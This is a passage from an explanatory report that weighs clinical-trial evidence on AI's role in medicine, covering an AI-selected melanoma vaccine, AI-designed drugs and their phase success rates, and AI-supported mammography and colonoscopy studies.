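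We can learn more about the molecule from this comparison than from the placebo trials. Both pills block TYK2, so the choice of target cannot explain why one cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients as the other. The difference must come from the molecules and their doses, and Nimbus's software helped to design the molecule in the more effective pill. But the trial was not a test of AI against ordinary chemistry, because Nimbus's chemists also worked on the molecule and Takeda chose the dose. Later drugs for a known target also tend to improve on the first, whatever methods their makers use, because their makers can learn from it. We cannot separate these explanations with a single pair of drugs.

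Nimbus's objection to the label "first AI-approved drug" fits this evidence. If the FDA approves the pill in early 2027, the approval will show that heavy use of simulation, with some machine learning, can contribute to an excellent drug for a known target, but it will provide little evidence about whether AI can find treatments for diseases that nobody yet knows how to treat.

### The personalised melanoma vaccine

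The vaccine, intismeran autogene, is for people who have had a melanoma surgically removed but are at high risk of it returning. Laboratories compare the genetic sequence of each patient's tumour with that of their healthy blood cells to find the tumour's mutations. Some mutations alter a protein fragment that the tumour cells display to T cells. The altered fragment is called a neoantigen, and T cells can learn to attack cells that carry it.

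Most mutations are useless for this purpose. The cell may never display the altered fragment, or no T cell may recognise it. Moderna's algorithms estimate which fragments are most likely to provoke an immune response and select up to 34, according to *Advancing the Fight Against Cancer through mRNA & AI* by Holen (2023), who then led the company's cancer drug development. Moderna then encodes the chosen fragments in a strand of mRNA, which the patient's cells use as temporary instructions for making them. Merck (2026) notes that the mRNA does not become part of the patient's DNA. Holen also describes software that schedules each patient's batch at the factory.

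The Phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, enrolled 1,137 patients. Two thirds received the vaccine every three weeks, for up to nine doses, together with Merck's drug Keytruda (pembrolizumab), which makes it harder for tumours to switch off T cells. The other third received Keytruda and placebo injections. The success that the companies announced in August 2026 came at an early, pre-planned check of the data, according to Gardner (2026), in *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*. The detailed results followed on 22 October, after a median follow-up of just over two years. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports them:

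| Outcome | Vaccine and Keytruda | Keytruda alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% | 0.58 (0.45–0.75) |
| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% | 0.62 (0.45–0.85) |
| Severe side effects linked to treatment | 14.2% | 13.4% | – |

A hazard ratio compares how fast an event happens in two groups. Patients on the vaccine had recurrences or died at 58% of the rate in the other group, which headlines reported as a 42% reduction. In absolute terms, about 30 of every 100 patients on Keytruda alone had a recurrence or died within two years, and adding the vaccine cut that to about 18. Doctors would have to vaccinate roughly eight people to spare one a recurrence or death over that period. About half of the vaccinated patients had fever, and about half had pain at the injection site.

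The timing of the benefit fits how the vaccine is meant to work. During the first six months, while patients were still receiving doses, the two groups did equally well (hazard ratio 0.99). After that, the vaccinated patients had recurrences or died at less than half the rate of the others (0.42). The companies planned this analysis before seeing the data, which makes it more trustworthy than a pattern noticed later.

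The trial has not yet shown that the vaccine helps people live longer. Too few patients have died to compare survival, although the companies report a favourable trend. The best available figures come from an earlier Phase 2b trial of 157 patients, which did not use a placebo. After five years, estimated survival was 92.2% with the vaccine and 71.3% without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The hazard ratio was 0.47, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.35, so the data would also fit no benefit or even some harm. Seven patients had died in each group. The vaccine group had a lower death rate because it was about twice as large, but a few more deaths would change these estimates considerably.

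The earlier trial also suggested a somewhat larger effect on recurrence, with a hazard ratio of 0.51 at five years. Investors had hoped for a similar result, and Moderna's share price fell by 21% after the Phase 3 results. The drop is weak evidence about whether the vaccine works. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets also said that giving immunotherapy before surgery may achieve similar results for less money. INTerpath-001 did not compare the vaccine with that approach.

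Of the results for the three medicines, this is the strongest evidence that a treatment works. A large randomised, placebo-controlled trial showed that the vaccine delays or prevents the return of a dangerous cancer. But the result is the least informative about AI, because the trial compared a vaccine with no vaccine. If Moderna had picked mutations by a simple rule, such as taking those that the tumour expresses most strongly, the vaccine might have worked much worse or almost as well.

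Studies of other personalised vaccines suggest that choosing mutations is still difficult. In their review, *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that cells display only about 22% of the fragments that software predicts they will. In a trial of a different mRNA vaccine, for pancreatic cancer, T cells responded to 25 of the 230 fragments given to patients (11%). In a small melanoma study, about 60% of the fragments provoked helper T cells, which support an immune attack, but only 16% provoked the killer T cells that carry it out. Wei and colleagues warn against comparing trials too closely because the vaccines and laboratory tests differ.

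A vaccine that contains many fragments can work even if the algorithm selects them poorly. In the Phase 2b melanoma trial, 91% of patients received the full 34 fragments. If only 11% of those worked, as in the pancreatic trial, a patient would still have three or four useful ones. A better algorithm might pick a few more that work, but nobody knows how much that would reduce recurrences.

Moderna's vaccine needs software to sort through each patient's mutations. This has to be done quickly because the tumour can change while the patient waits, and production took about six to eight weeks in the Phase 2b trial. Sorting by hand for thousands of patients would be impractical. Moderna could therefore argue that the realistic alternative to its algorithm is no vaccine at all, but this doesn't show that the vaccine needs AI, because it leaves open how much the more sophisticated algorithms add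 to a simple automatic rule.

### How a trial could measure AI's contribution

A trial could answer that question by adding a third group, whose vaccines contain mutations chosen by a simpler method. If AI selection accounted for half of the vaccine's 12-point advantage at two years, a standard calculation shows that researchers would need about 700 patients in each of the two vaccine groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. If AI selection accounted for only a tenth, they would need more than 16,000 in each group.

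Companies have little reason to pay for this. Regulators want to know whether the product is safe and effective, and a third group would not help answer that. It might also give some patients a vaccine the developer believes is worse.

A cheaper test is possible because one vaccine can hold many fragments. Researchers could let the AI choose half of them and a simpler method the other half, then measure which ones each patient's T cells respond to. The trial could be much smaller because each patient would serve as their own comparison. It would show whether the AI picks better fragments, though a stronger T-cell response does not guarantee fewer recurrences. Wei and colleagues also call for prospective benchmarking, which means fixing the predictions in advance and then checking them against real immune responses.

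The problem is even harder for rentosertib and zasocitinib, because each is a single molecule and nobody can rerun its discovery without AI to see what chemists would have found. The nearest substitute is to compare many AI-discovered drugs with many others, which requires an agreed definition of "AI-discovered" and a fair comparison group.

The medicines in these trials also came from software that is now old. Nimbus began its modelling around 2016, Insilico's TNIK compound was already in human trials by the early 2020s, and the melanoma vaccine entered Phase 3 in 2023. All three relied on specialised programs, not today's frontier models. If the medicines succeed, that will support the general idea that computation can improve drug discovery, but their results, good or bad, are not direct evidence about what a model like Claude could contribute. A drug that such a model helps to invent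 in 2026 is unlikely to have Phase 3 results before the 2030s unless development becomes much faster.

### Other cancer drugs in human trials

The melanoma vaccine is the only one of the three medicines that treats cancer, and the approach behind it did not come from AI. Several companies have used AI or simulation to design conventional cancer drugs, but most of these are at an early stage. The companies themselves reported the results in the table, in the years shown.

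| Drug and company | Role of the software | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zovegalisib (RLY-2608), Relay Therapeutics | Simulated the movement of a known target to design a molecule | Phase 3 in breast cancer since 2025 | In an earlier trial, half of patients went at least 10.3 months before their cancer grew or they died (2025) |
| SGR-1505, Schrödinger | Physics-based design for a known target | Phase 1 in blood cancers | 22% of patients responded (2025) |
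| REC-617, Recursion | AI-guided design for a known target | Phase 1/2 in solid tumours | One confirmed partial response, in ovarian cancer (2024) |
| REC-4881, Recursion | Found a new use for an existing drug | Phase 1b/2 in inherited bowel polyps, which can become cancer | Polyp burden fell by a median of 43% in 13 weeks (2025) |
| ISM3412 and ISM6331, Insilico Medicine | AI-generated molecules for known targets | Phase 1 in solid tumours | Still finding a safe dose (2025) |
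| No named candidate, Isomorphic Labs | Structure prediction and molecule design | No human trial as of January 2026 | None; the company then expected its first trial by the end of 2026 |

None of these results comes from a comparison with another treatment. Tumours rarely shrink by themselves, so a response in a small trial is good evidence that a drug acts on the cancer, but it does not show that patients live longer or do better than they would on an existing drug.

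Relay's zovegalisib comes closest to providing such evidence. It targets an enzyme called PI3Kα, which is mutated in many breast cancers. Older drugs also block the normal form of the enzyme, which helps to control blood sugar, so patients often cannot tolerate high doses. Relay wanted to block mainly the mutant form, so it simulated how the two forms move and looked for differences that a molecule could exploit. A more selective drug can be taken at a dose high enough to work, so AI and simulation could plausibly improve results in patients even when the target is old.

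The 10.3 months is longer than the 7.3 months that patients went without progression in the main trial of capivasertib, an approved drug that acts on the same signalling pathway. But the trials enrolled different patients, and differences in how ill they were or what treatment they had already received could explain the gap. Relay's Phase 3 trial compares the drugs directly by randomly assigning patients to zovegalisib or capivasertib, each given with the hormone drug fulvestrant.

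## Trials of AI in cancer screening and diagnosis

AI has come further in reading medical images than in making cancer drugs. In Sweden, researchers have completed a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in more than 100,000 women, about 90 times as many people as in the melanoma vaccine's Phase 3 trial. But because this software only detects cancers, a trial has to show that patients benefit from the extra cancers it finds.

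### Why image reading came first

A mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, reaches the radiologist as a digital file, so a program can work from the same image the doctor sees. Screening programmes also keep large archives of old scans, and later medical records show which of those women had cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Vara used such records to train its software on more than 2 million images. Radiologists drew outlines on more than 200,000 of them. Biopsies helped to distinguish malignant growths from benign ones, and a woman's next screening confirmed that an earlier "normal" result was correct. That confirmation can take two years, far longer than a hacker waits to learn whether an attack worked, but for archived scans it is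 already available.

The task is also narrow. The program scores a scan or marks a suspicious spot, which a radiologist can check by looking at it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon outperform radiologists at this kind of work. The programs in the screening trials below are specialised image readers, not frontier models.

### The MASAI trial

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. This takes a lot of their time, even though most scans show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans need a second reader.

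*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers later excluded 19. The software, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see what the software had detected.

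| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% | – |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | – |

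The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Among the first 80,033 women, doctors called back 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group for further tests, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

These are good results for a health service short of radiologists, but they come from one national programme and one AI product. In early 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with published results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

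### Why interval cancers are a better test

The main outcome of MASAI was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds after a negative screen, often because symptoms have begun. Readers missed some of these cancers on the scan, while others grew afterwards. A detection count can rise because screening finds more harmless growths, but interval cancers should fall only if screening catches cancers that would soon have become a problem.

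The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, which they defined as a rate of interval cancers less than 20% higher. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test, with far less work for radiologists. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The difference was about 11 women out of roughly 53,000 in each group.

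The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds. For example, it had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48. These differences favour AI, but the numbers are small and the researchers present them only as descriptive results.

A large fall in interval cancers may not be possible. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the screening scans of 119 Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% of the scans and nothing suspicious in the other 69%. If Swedish scans are similar, a radiologist who caught every visible sign would prevent only about a third of interval cancers. Software may detect patterns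 that people cannot see, but in MASAI a woman with a high score was called back for tests only if a radiologist agreed that something looked wrong.

Newer software does not necessarily flag more interval cancers. When researchers ran two versions of Transpara on old scans from Norway, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

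The higher sensitivity in the AI group follows largely from the number of cancers detected, so it adds little separate evidence of benefit. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so finding more harmless cancers also raises it.

Nobody knows yet whether AI-supported screening saves lives. None of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez notes. Such deaths take years to occur and are rare among women in a screening programme, so a trial would have to be very large. If, for illustration, 2 in every 1,000 women screened in the usual way died of breast cancer within ten years, and AI support prevented a tenth of those deaths, researchers would need about 750,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Longer survival after diagnosis would not show that AI saves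 lives, because earlier detection lengthens the time between diagnosis and death even when it doesn't delay death.

### PRAIM and the limits of observation

The German PRAIM study was over four times as large as MASAI and took place in routine care. Eisemann and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists from a group of 119 read each woman's mammograms. At least one of the two used Vara's AI-supported viewer for 260,739 women, and neither used it for the other 201,079.

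Vara's software tagged 57% of the scans as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net", which showed an alert if a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, and marked the suspicious area for the radiologist to check again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers in scans the software had tagged as normal.

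After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7 to 30.8%). The radiologists with AI support called back slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The adjustment matters because PRAIM was observational. The radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans quickly in the AI viewer, then switched for the rest to their usual software, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. This moved likely cancers into the comparison group. The researchers discovered the problem only while collecting the data and had to change their planned analysis.

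The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that could plausibly have been in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. The correction changed the results a great deal. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the comparison group 6.0, a gap of less than 8%, and radiologists called back *more* women in the AI group, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

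Several checks support the correction. Other ways of adjusting the figures gave similar answers, and the same analysis of a sham intervention found almost no effect, as it should. But an adjustment can remove only the differences it takes into account. Two scans without a "normal" tag can look very different to a radiologist, and if that impression influenced the choice of viewer, some bias could remain. Random assignment, as in MASAI, prevents this because nobody's impression affects which group a woman joins. Some of the PRAIM researchers also work for Vara. The study is most useful as evidence that a benefit like the one in MASAI can appear with different software, at many sites and among ordinary radiologists.

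The researchers also used past data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and the AI group's detection rate would still have been nearly 17% higher. Regulators have since moved towards allowing this. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that Vara received European certification in September 2026 to report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist's review.

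### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would die of something else before they caused any harm. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the biopsy correctly identifies a cancer. The patient then goes through treatment without benefit.

A higher detection rate can include overdiagnosis, as an example using MASAI's detection rates shows. Among 10,000 women, standard reading finds 50 cancers and AI-supported reading finds 64. The trial's interval-cancer rates suggest that about 2 of the 14 extra cancers would otherwise have been found between screenings. Suppose that 8 more would have been found at the next screening and that the remaining 4 would never have caused any harm. All 14 women may have surgery, but it could only harm those 4. If the next screening would instead have found all 12 of the cancers not found between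 screenings, there would be no overdiagnosis, but the detection count would still be 64.

No doctor can tell which of the 14 women are the 4, because nobody leaves a diagnosed cancer untreated to see what happens. Bulliard, a public-health researcher in Lausanne, and his co-authors point out that reliable figures from randomised trials do not exist and never will, so researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis from observational data or models. Chaltiel and Hill note in *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* that estimates for breast screening in general range from 0% to over 50%.

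The PRAIM results give some reason for concern. With AI support, radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women, but about 60% of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so. DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Among the invasive cancers, radiologists with AI found more of the slowest-growing grade and fewer of the most aggressive grade.

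MASAI looks more reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says that most of the extra cancers found in the trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, since doctors hope to catch these cancers early. But a small tumour that has not spread could also be one that would never have spread. Results from the next screening round would help to decide between these explanations, because that round should find fewer cancers if AI mostly caught them sooner, but not if the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

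### Loss of skill among doctors

Doctors have also tested AI in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software draws a box around possible growths on the screen to help doctors find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and in 36.7% when they did not. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, though, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI leads to fewer bowel cancers or deaths.

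A Polish study published in 2025 raised the possibility that the same software makes doctors worse when they work without it. Four centres introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

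The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have found less. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The patients differed too, but the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference would tend to raise detection. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per patient did not change.

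Later work has not confirmed the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
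|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group had become clearly better or worse at working alone. A three-year Japanese study also found that unaided detection did not decline, though the doctors may have improved over that time anyway.

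The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, so they may have paid less attention on the days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Norwegian researchers also did not count growths under 5 mm, so they could have missed a decline in how often doctors spotted the smallest ones.

An experiment that Sánchez reviews gives more direct evidence that doctors follow AI when it is wrong. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers rated only 45.5% of scans correctly, down from 82.3%, and the least experienced 19.8%, down from 79.7%. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than real software would get wrong, so the drop in routine screening is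 probably smaller. Vara's safety net reduces this risk for suspicious scans by showing its alert only after the radiologist has judged the scan, but the "normal" tag is visible from the start.

### What US authorisation requires

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, up from 950 in an earlier version reported in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Radiology accounted for 1,104 of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, or 76%. The FDA says the list is not complete.

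Most of these devices did not have to pass anything like a Phase 3 trial. About 96% came through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the comparison covers the device's purpose, technology and performance in tests. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate procedure called De Novo. Generally, only high-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply clinical evidence. Of the 1,614 entries IntuitionLabs counted, 21 came through premarket approval.

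Authorisation is therefore weak evidence that patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices authorised by early December 2025 to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Only three devices had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or return visits to hospital. The others may still work well, but the number of authorised devices measures AI's spread through medicine rather than its effect on health.

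The list is even less informative about frontier models, because as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of whether such a model helps doctors to reach a diagnosis from a written case. Fifty doctors worked through six cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why doctors with the model scored lower than the model alone. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one.

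## Success and failure rates across AI drug programmes

More than a hundred medicines made with some help from AI have entered human testing, and most have no detailed published results like those of rentosertib or the melanoma vaccine. Analysts have pooled these programmes to calculate the share that passes each phase. In the first such count, AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 in 80 to 90% of cases, far more often than usual, and Phase 2 in about 40%, which is close to average. Investor reports, scientific reviews and news stories now cite both figures.

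### The count behind the figures

Jayatunga and colleagues published this count in *Drug Discovery Today* in June 2024. All worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), according to Dimensions, a research-data company. BCG advises drug companies, so it had some interest in a promising result.

The BCG team looked only at "AI-native" companies, which built their drug discovery around AI, and found 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed Phase 1, and 21 of those had succeeded (88%). Ten had completed Phase 2, and four of those had succeeded.

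This way of choosing companies leaves out molecules that large drug companies found with their own AI. Among the companies included, the count defines "AI-discovered" broadly. A drug qualified if AI had found its target, designed the molecule, or only suggested a new use for an existing drug.

The success rates also depend on how success is defined. Some of the failures in both phases were drugs that companies dropped for business reasons, so the percentages do not measure safety or efficacy alone. With so few drugs, one or two borderline cases can change the result. DSP-1181, for example, was an early AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its developers stopped after Phase 1 even though it had looked safe, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether the criterion is safety or progress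 to Phase 2. Phase 2 results have the same problem. The main endpoint of a small Phase 2a trial may be safety, as it was for rentosertib, so the trial can succeed without showing that the drug works.

### How much ten trials can show

Four successes in ten trials are compatible with a wide range of true success rates. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation for small samples, runs from about 17% to 69%. Sertkaya and Berger's figure for ordinary drugs, 35.9%, is well inside that range. If AI made no difference and each drug had that chance of success, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about half the time. If AI had raised the chance to 60%, ten drugs would produce four or fewer about one time in six. However, the data count against a doubling to 72%, which would produce four or fewer successes only about 3% of the time.

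Whether 40% is a good success rate also depends on the baseline. BCG's team compared it with a historical range of 30 to 40% and called it ordinary. PitchBook, a company that sells investment data, compared it with an industry average of 29% and concluded that AI companies were ahead, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook did mention that only ten trials had finished, which is too few to support a claim of an 11-point lead.

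The Phase 1 result is more solid. With 21 successes out of 24, the 95% range for the success rate is about 69% to 96%. This is above the usual historical estimates of 40 to 65%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole lead over them, though factors other than AI might. The range only just includes the rate of roughly 70% in the FDA's public guide.

PitchBook's suggestion that AI companies may be choosing better targets doesn't fit well with a lead confined to Phase 1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the idea about the disease. The review also describes two cancer drugs, developed mainly by conventional methods, that illustrate the difference. MRTX1133 blocks a mutant form of KRAS, a protein that drives many tumours. Its developer ended the Phase 1 trial early, reportedly because the amount of drug in patients'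 bodies varied too much. Another company's drug, daraxonrasib, acts on the same family of proteins. It raised median survival in previously treated pancreatic cancer from 6.6 to 13.2 months, and the FDA approved it in August 2026. The family of targets was therefore sound, and MRTX1133 apparently failed because of the molecule.

If AI prevents failures like that of MRTX1133, drugs developed with AI should do better than other drugs in Phase 1 and about as well in Phase 2. The BCG count fits this pattern.

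### Newer counts

The IQVIA Institute's 2026 report on drug development makes a fairer comparison, setting AI drugs against other programmes at companies of a similar size rather than against a historical average. The comparison covers "emerging" companies, which Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025* defines as those with research budgets of up to about $200 million a year. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes at these companies succeeded in Phase 1. In Phase 2 they did about as well as other programmes, and too few had reached the end of Phase 3 to analyse.

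Roland, a research director at IQVIA, calls the Phase 1 lead substantial but doesn't give the success rate for the other programmes or the size of either group, saying only that the AI group was "relatively small". The size matters because if there were 40 AI-enabled programmes, for example, the 95% confidence interval around their 75% success rate would run from 60% to 86%, and the lower end would be an ordinary Phase 1 rate.

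IQVIA's analysts checked that each programme had used AI, which is better than accepting a company's word. But "AI-enabled" is an even looser label than "AI-discovered", because it includes programmes in which AI only helped to choose which disease or group of patients to test a molecule in.

Roland reasonably argues that the AI group's Phase 1 lead matters, because its Phase 2 success rate was no lower than its peers'. If AI were merely pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2. Because the AI group didn't lose its lead in Phase 2, a larger share of its drugs got through both phases, although IQVIA found no improvement in success rates across the industry as a whole.

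A third count indicates how many more results are coming. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), researchers at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology counted 117 AI-enabled medicines from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, and far fewer had completed a later phase. These numbers do not give a success rate, because a drug can complete a trial phase and still have failed it.

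### Where a higher success rate would matter most

A drug must pass every phase, so its chance of approval is the product of the separate success rates. With Sertkaya and Berger's rates, a drug entering Phase 1 has a 12.5% chance:

0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883 = 0.125

The table changes the success rate of one phase at a time and keeps the others at their historical rates. It also shows how many drugs must enter Phases 1 and 2, on average, to produce one approval, and what the trials would cost. The costs are based on averages from Santoro (2026) in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, which are about $4 million for a Phase 1 study, $13 million for Phase 2 and $20 million for Phase 3, though Phase 3 trials often cost far more.

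| Assumption | Chance of approval | Drugs entering Phase 1 per approval | Drugs entering Phase 2 per approval | Trial costs per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 12.5% | 8.0 | 4.8 | $129 million |
| Phase 1 at 75% (IQVIA) | 15.6% | 6.4 | 4.8 | $123 million |
| Phase 1 at 87.5% (BCG) | 18.2% | 5.5 | 4.8 | $119 million |
| Phase 2 up by the same 27 points, to 63% | 22.0% | 4.5 | 2.7 | $88 million |
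| No failures in Phase 1 | 20.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | $116 million |
| No failures in Phase 2 | 34.8% | 2.9 | 1.7 | $69 million |

Even if every drug passed Phase 1, the chance of approval would rise only to about 21%. Raising the Phase 2 success rate to 63% would increase it slightly more. The two improvements differ more in their effect on cost. A better Phase 2 rate cuts the number of drugs needed in both phases, while a better Phase 1 rate cuts only the number entering Phase 1, so companies would still have to put 4.8 drugs through Phase 2 for each one that reaches the market.

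With a Phase 1 success rate of 87.5% instead of 60.2%, 100 new candidates would require about 88 Phase 2 trials instead of 60. That increase illustrates the bottleneck that Bruce Booth and Pearlman worry about. More drugs would be approved, but somebody would first have to pay for the extra trials, and most of the drugs in them would still fail.

Santoro reports that BCG expects the chance of approval roughly to double, from 5–10% to 9–18%, if Phase 3 rates stay as they were. The doubling depends on a low baseline, in which only about half of ordinary drugs pass Phase 1. With Sertkaya and Berger's higher historical rates, BCG's results for Phases 1 and 2 (87.5% and 40%) would multiply the chance by about 1.6, from 12.5% to 20%. About three quarters of that gain comes from Phase 1. In the FDA guide's figures, which AIAIAI.FYI also uses, about 70% of drugs already pass Phase 1, so a rate of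 87.5% would improve the overall chance by only a quarter. PitchBook's projection of a rise from 8% to 18% uses the top of BCG's range.

### Programmes that failed

The known failures suggest why Phase 2 success rates have not clearly improved. Recursion tested its lead drug, REC-994, in people with a disease that causes abnormal clusters of blood vessels in the brain. Early data hinted at a benefit, but the company dropped the drug in 2025 when, as Santoro puts it, the efficacy signal "failed to hold". BenevolentAI's lead drug, the eczema treatment BEN-2293, failed in Phase 2a. Exscientia gave up a cancer drug that blocks the A2A receptor, which tumours can use to suppress immune cells. According to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*, the company stopped after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect. This pointed to a problem with the target, which a better molecule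 could not have solved.

Verge Genomics was more ambitious and used AI to look for the biology behind amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the company's candidate, VRG50635, never got beyond an early trial. Many conventional ALS drugs have also failed, so we can learn little about the method from one failure, except that AI-identified drugs can fail too.

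Some programmes fail on safety, which AI is supposed to improve. Schrödinger, whose software also helped discover zasocitinib, halted its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in Phase 1 after two treatment-related deaths. It did so even though doctors accept greater risks in early leukaemia trials than they would for a psoriasis pill, because the patients are often very ill and have few other options. Software can predict how tightly a molecule will bind to its target much better than it can predict the molecule's full effects in a sick person.

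These cases cannot give a failure rate, because they are the ones that companies announced or journalists noticed. A small company can drop a programme without announcing it, by removing it from a list on its website.

### Biases in the counts

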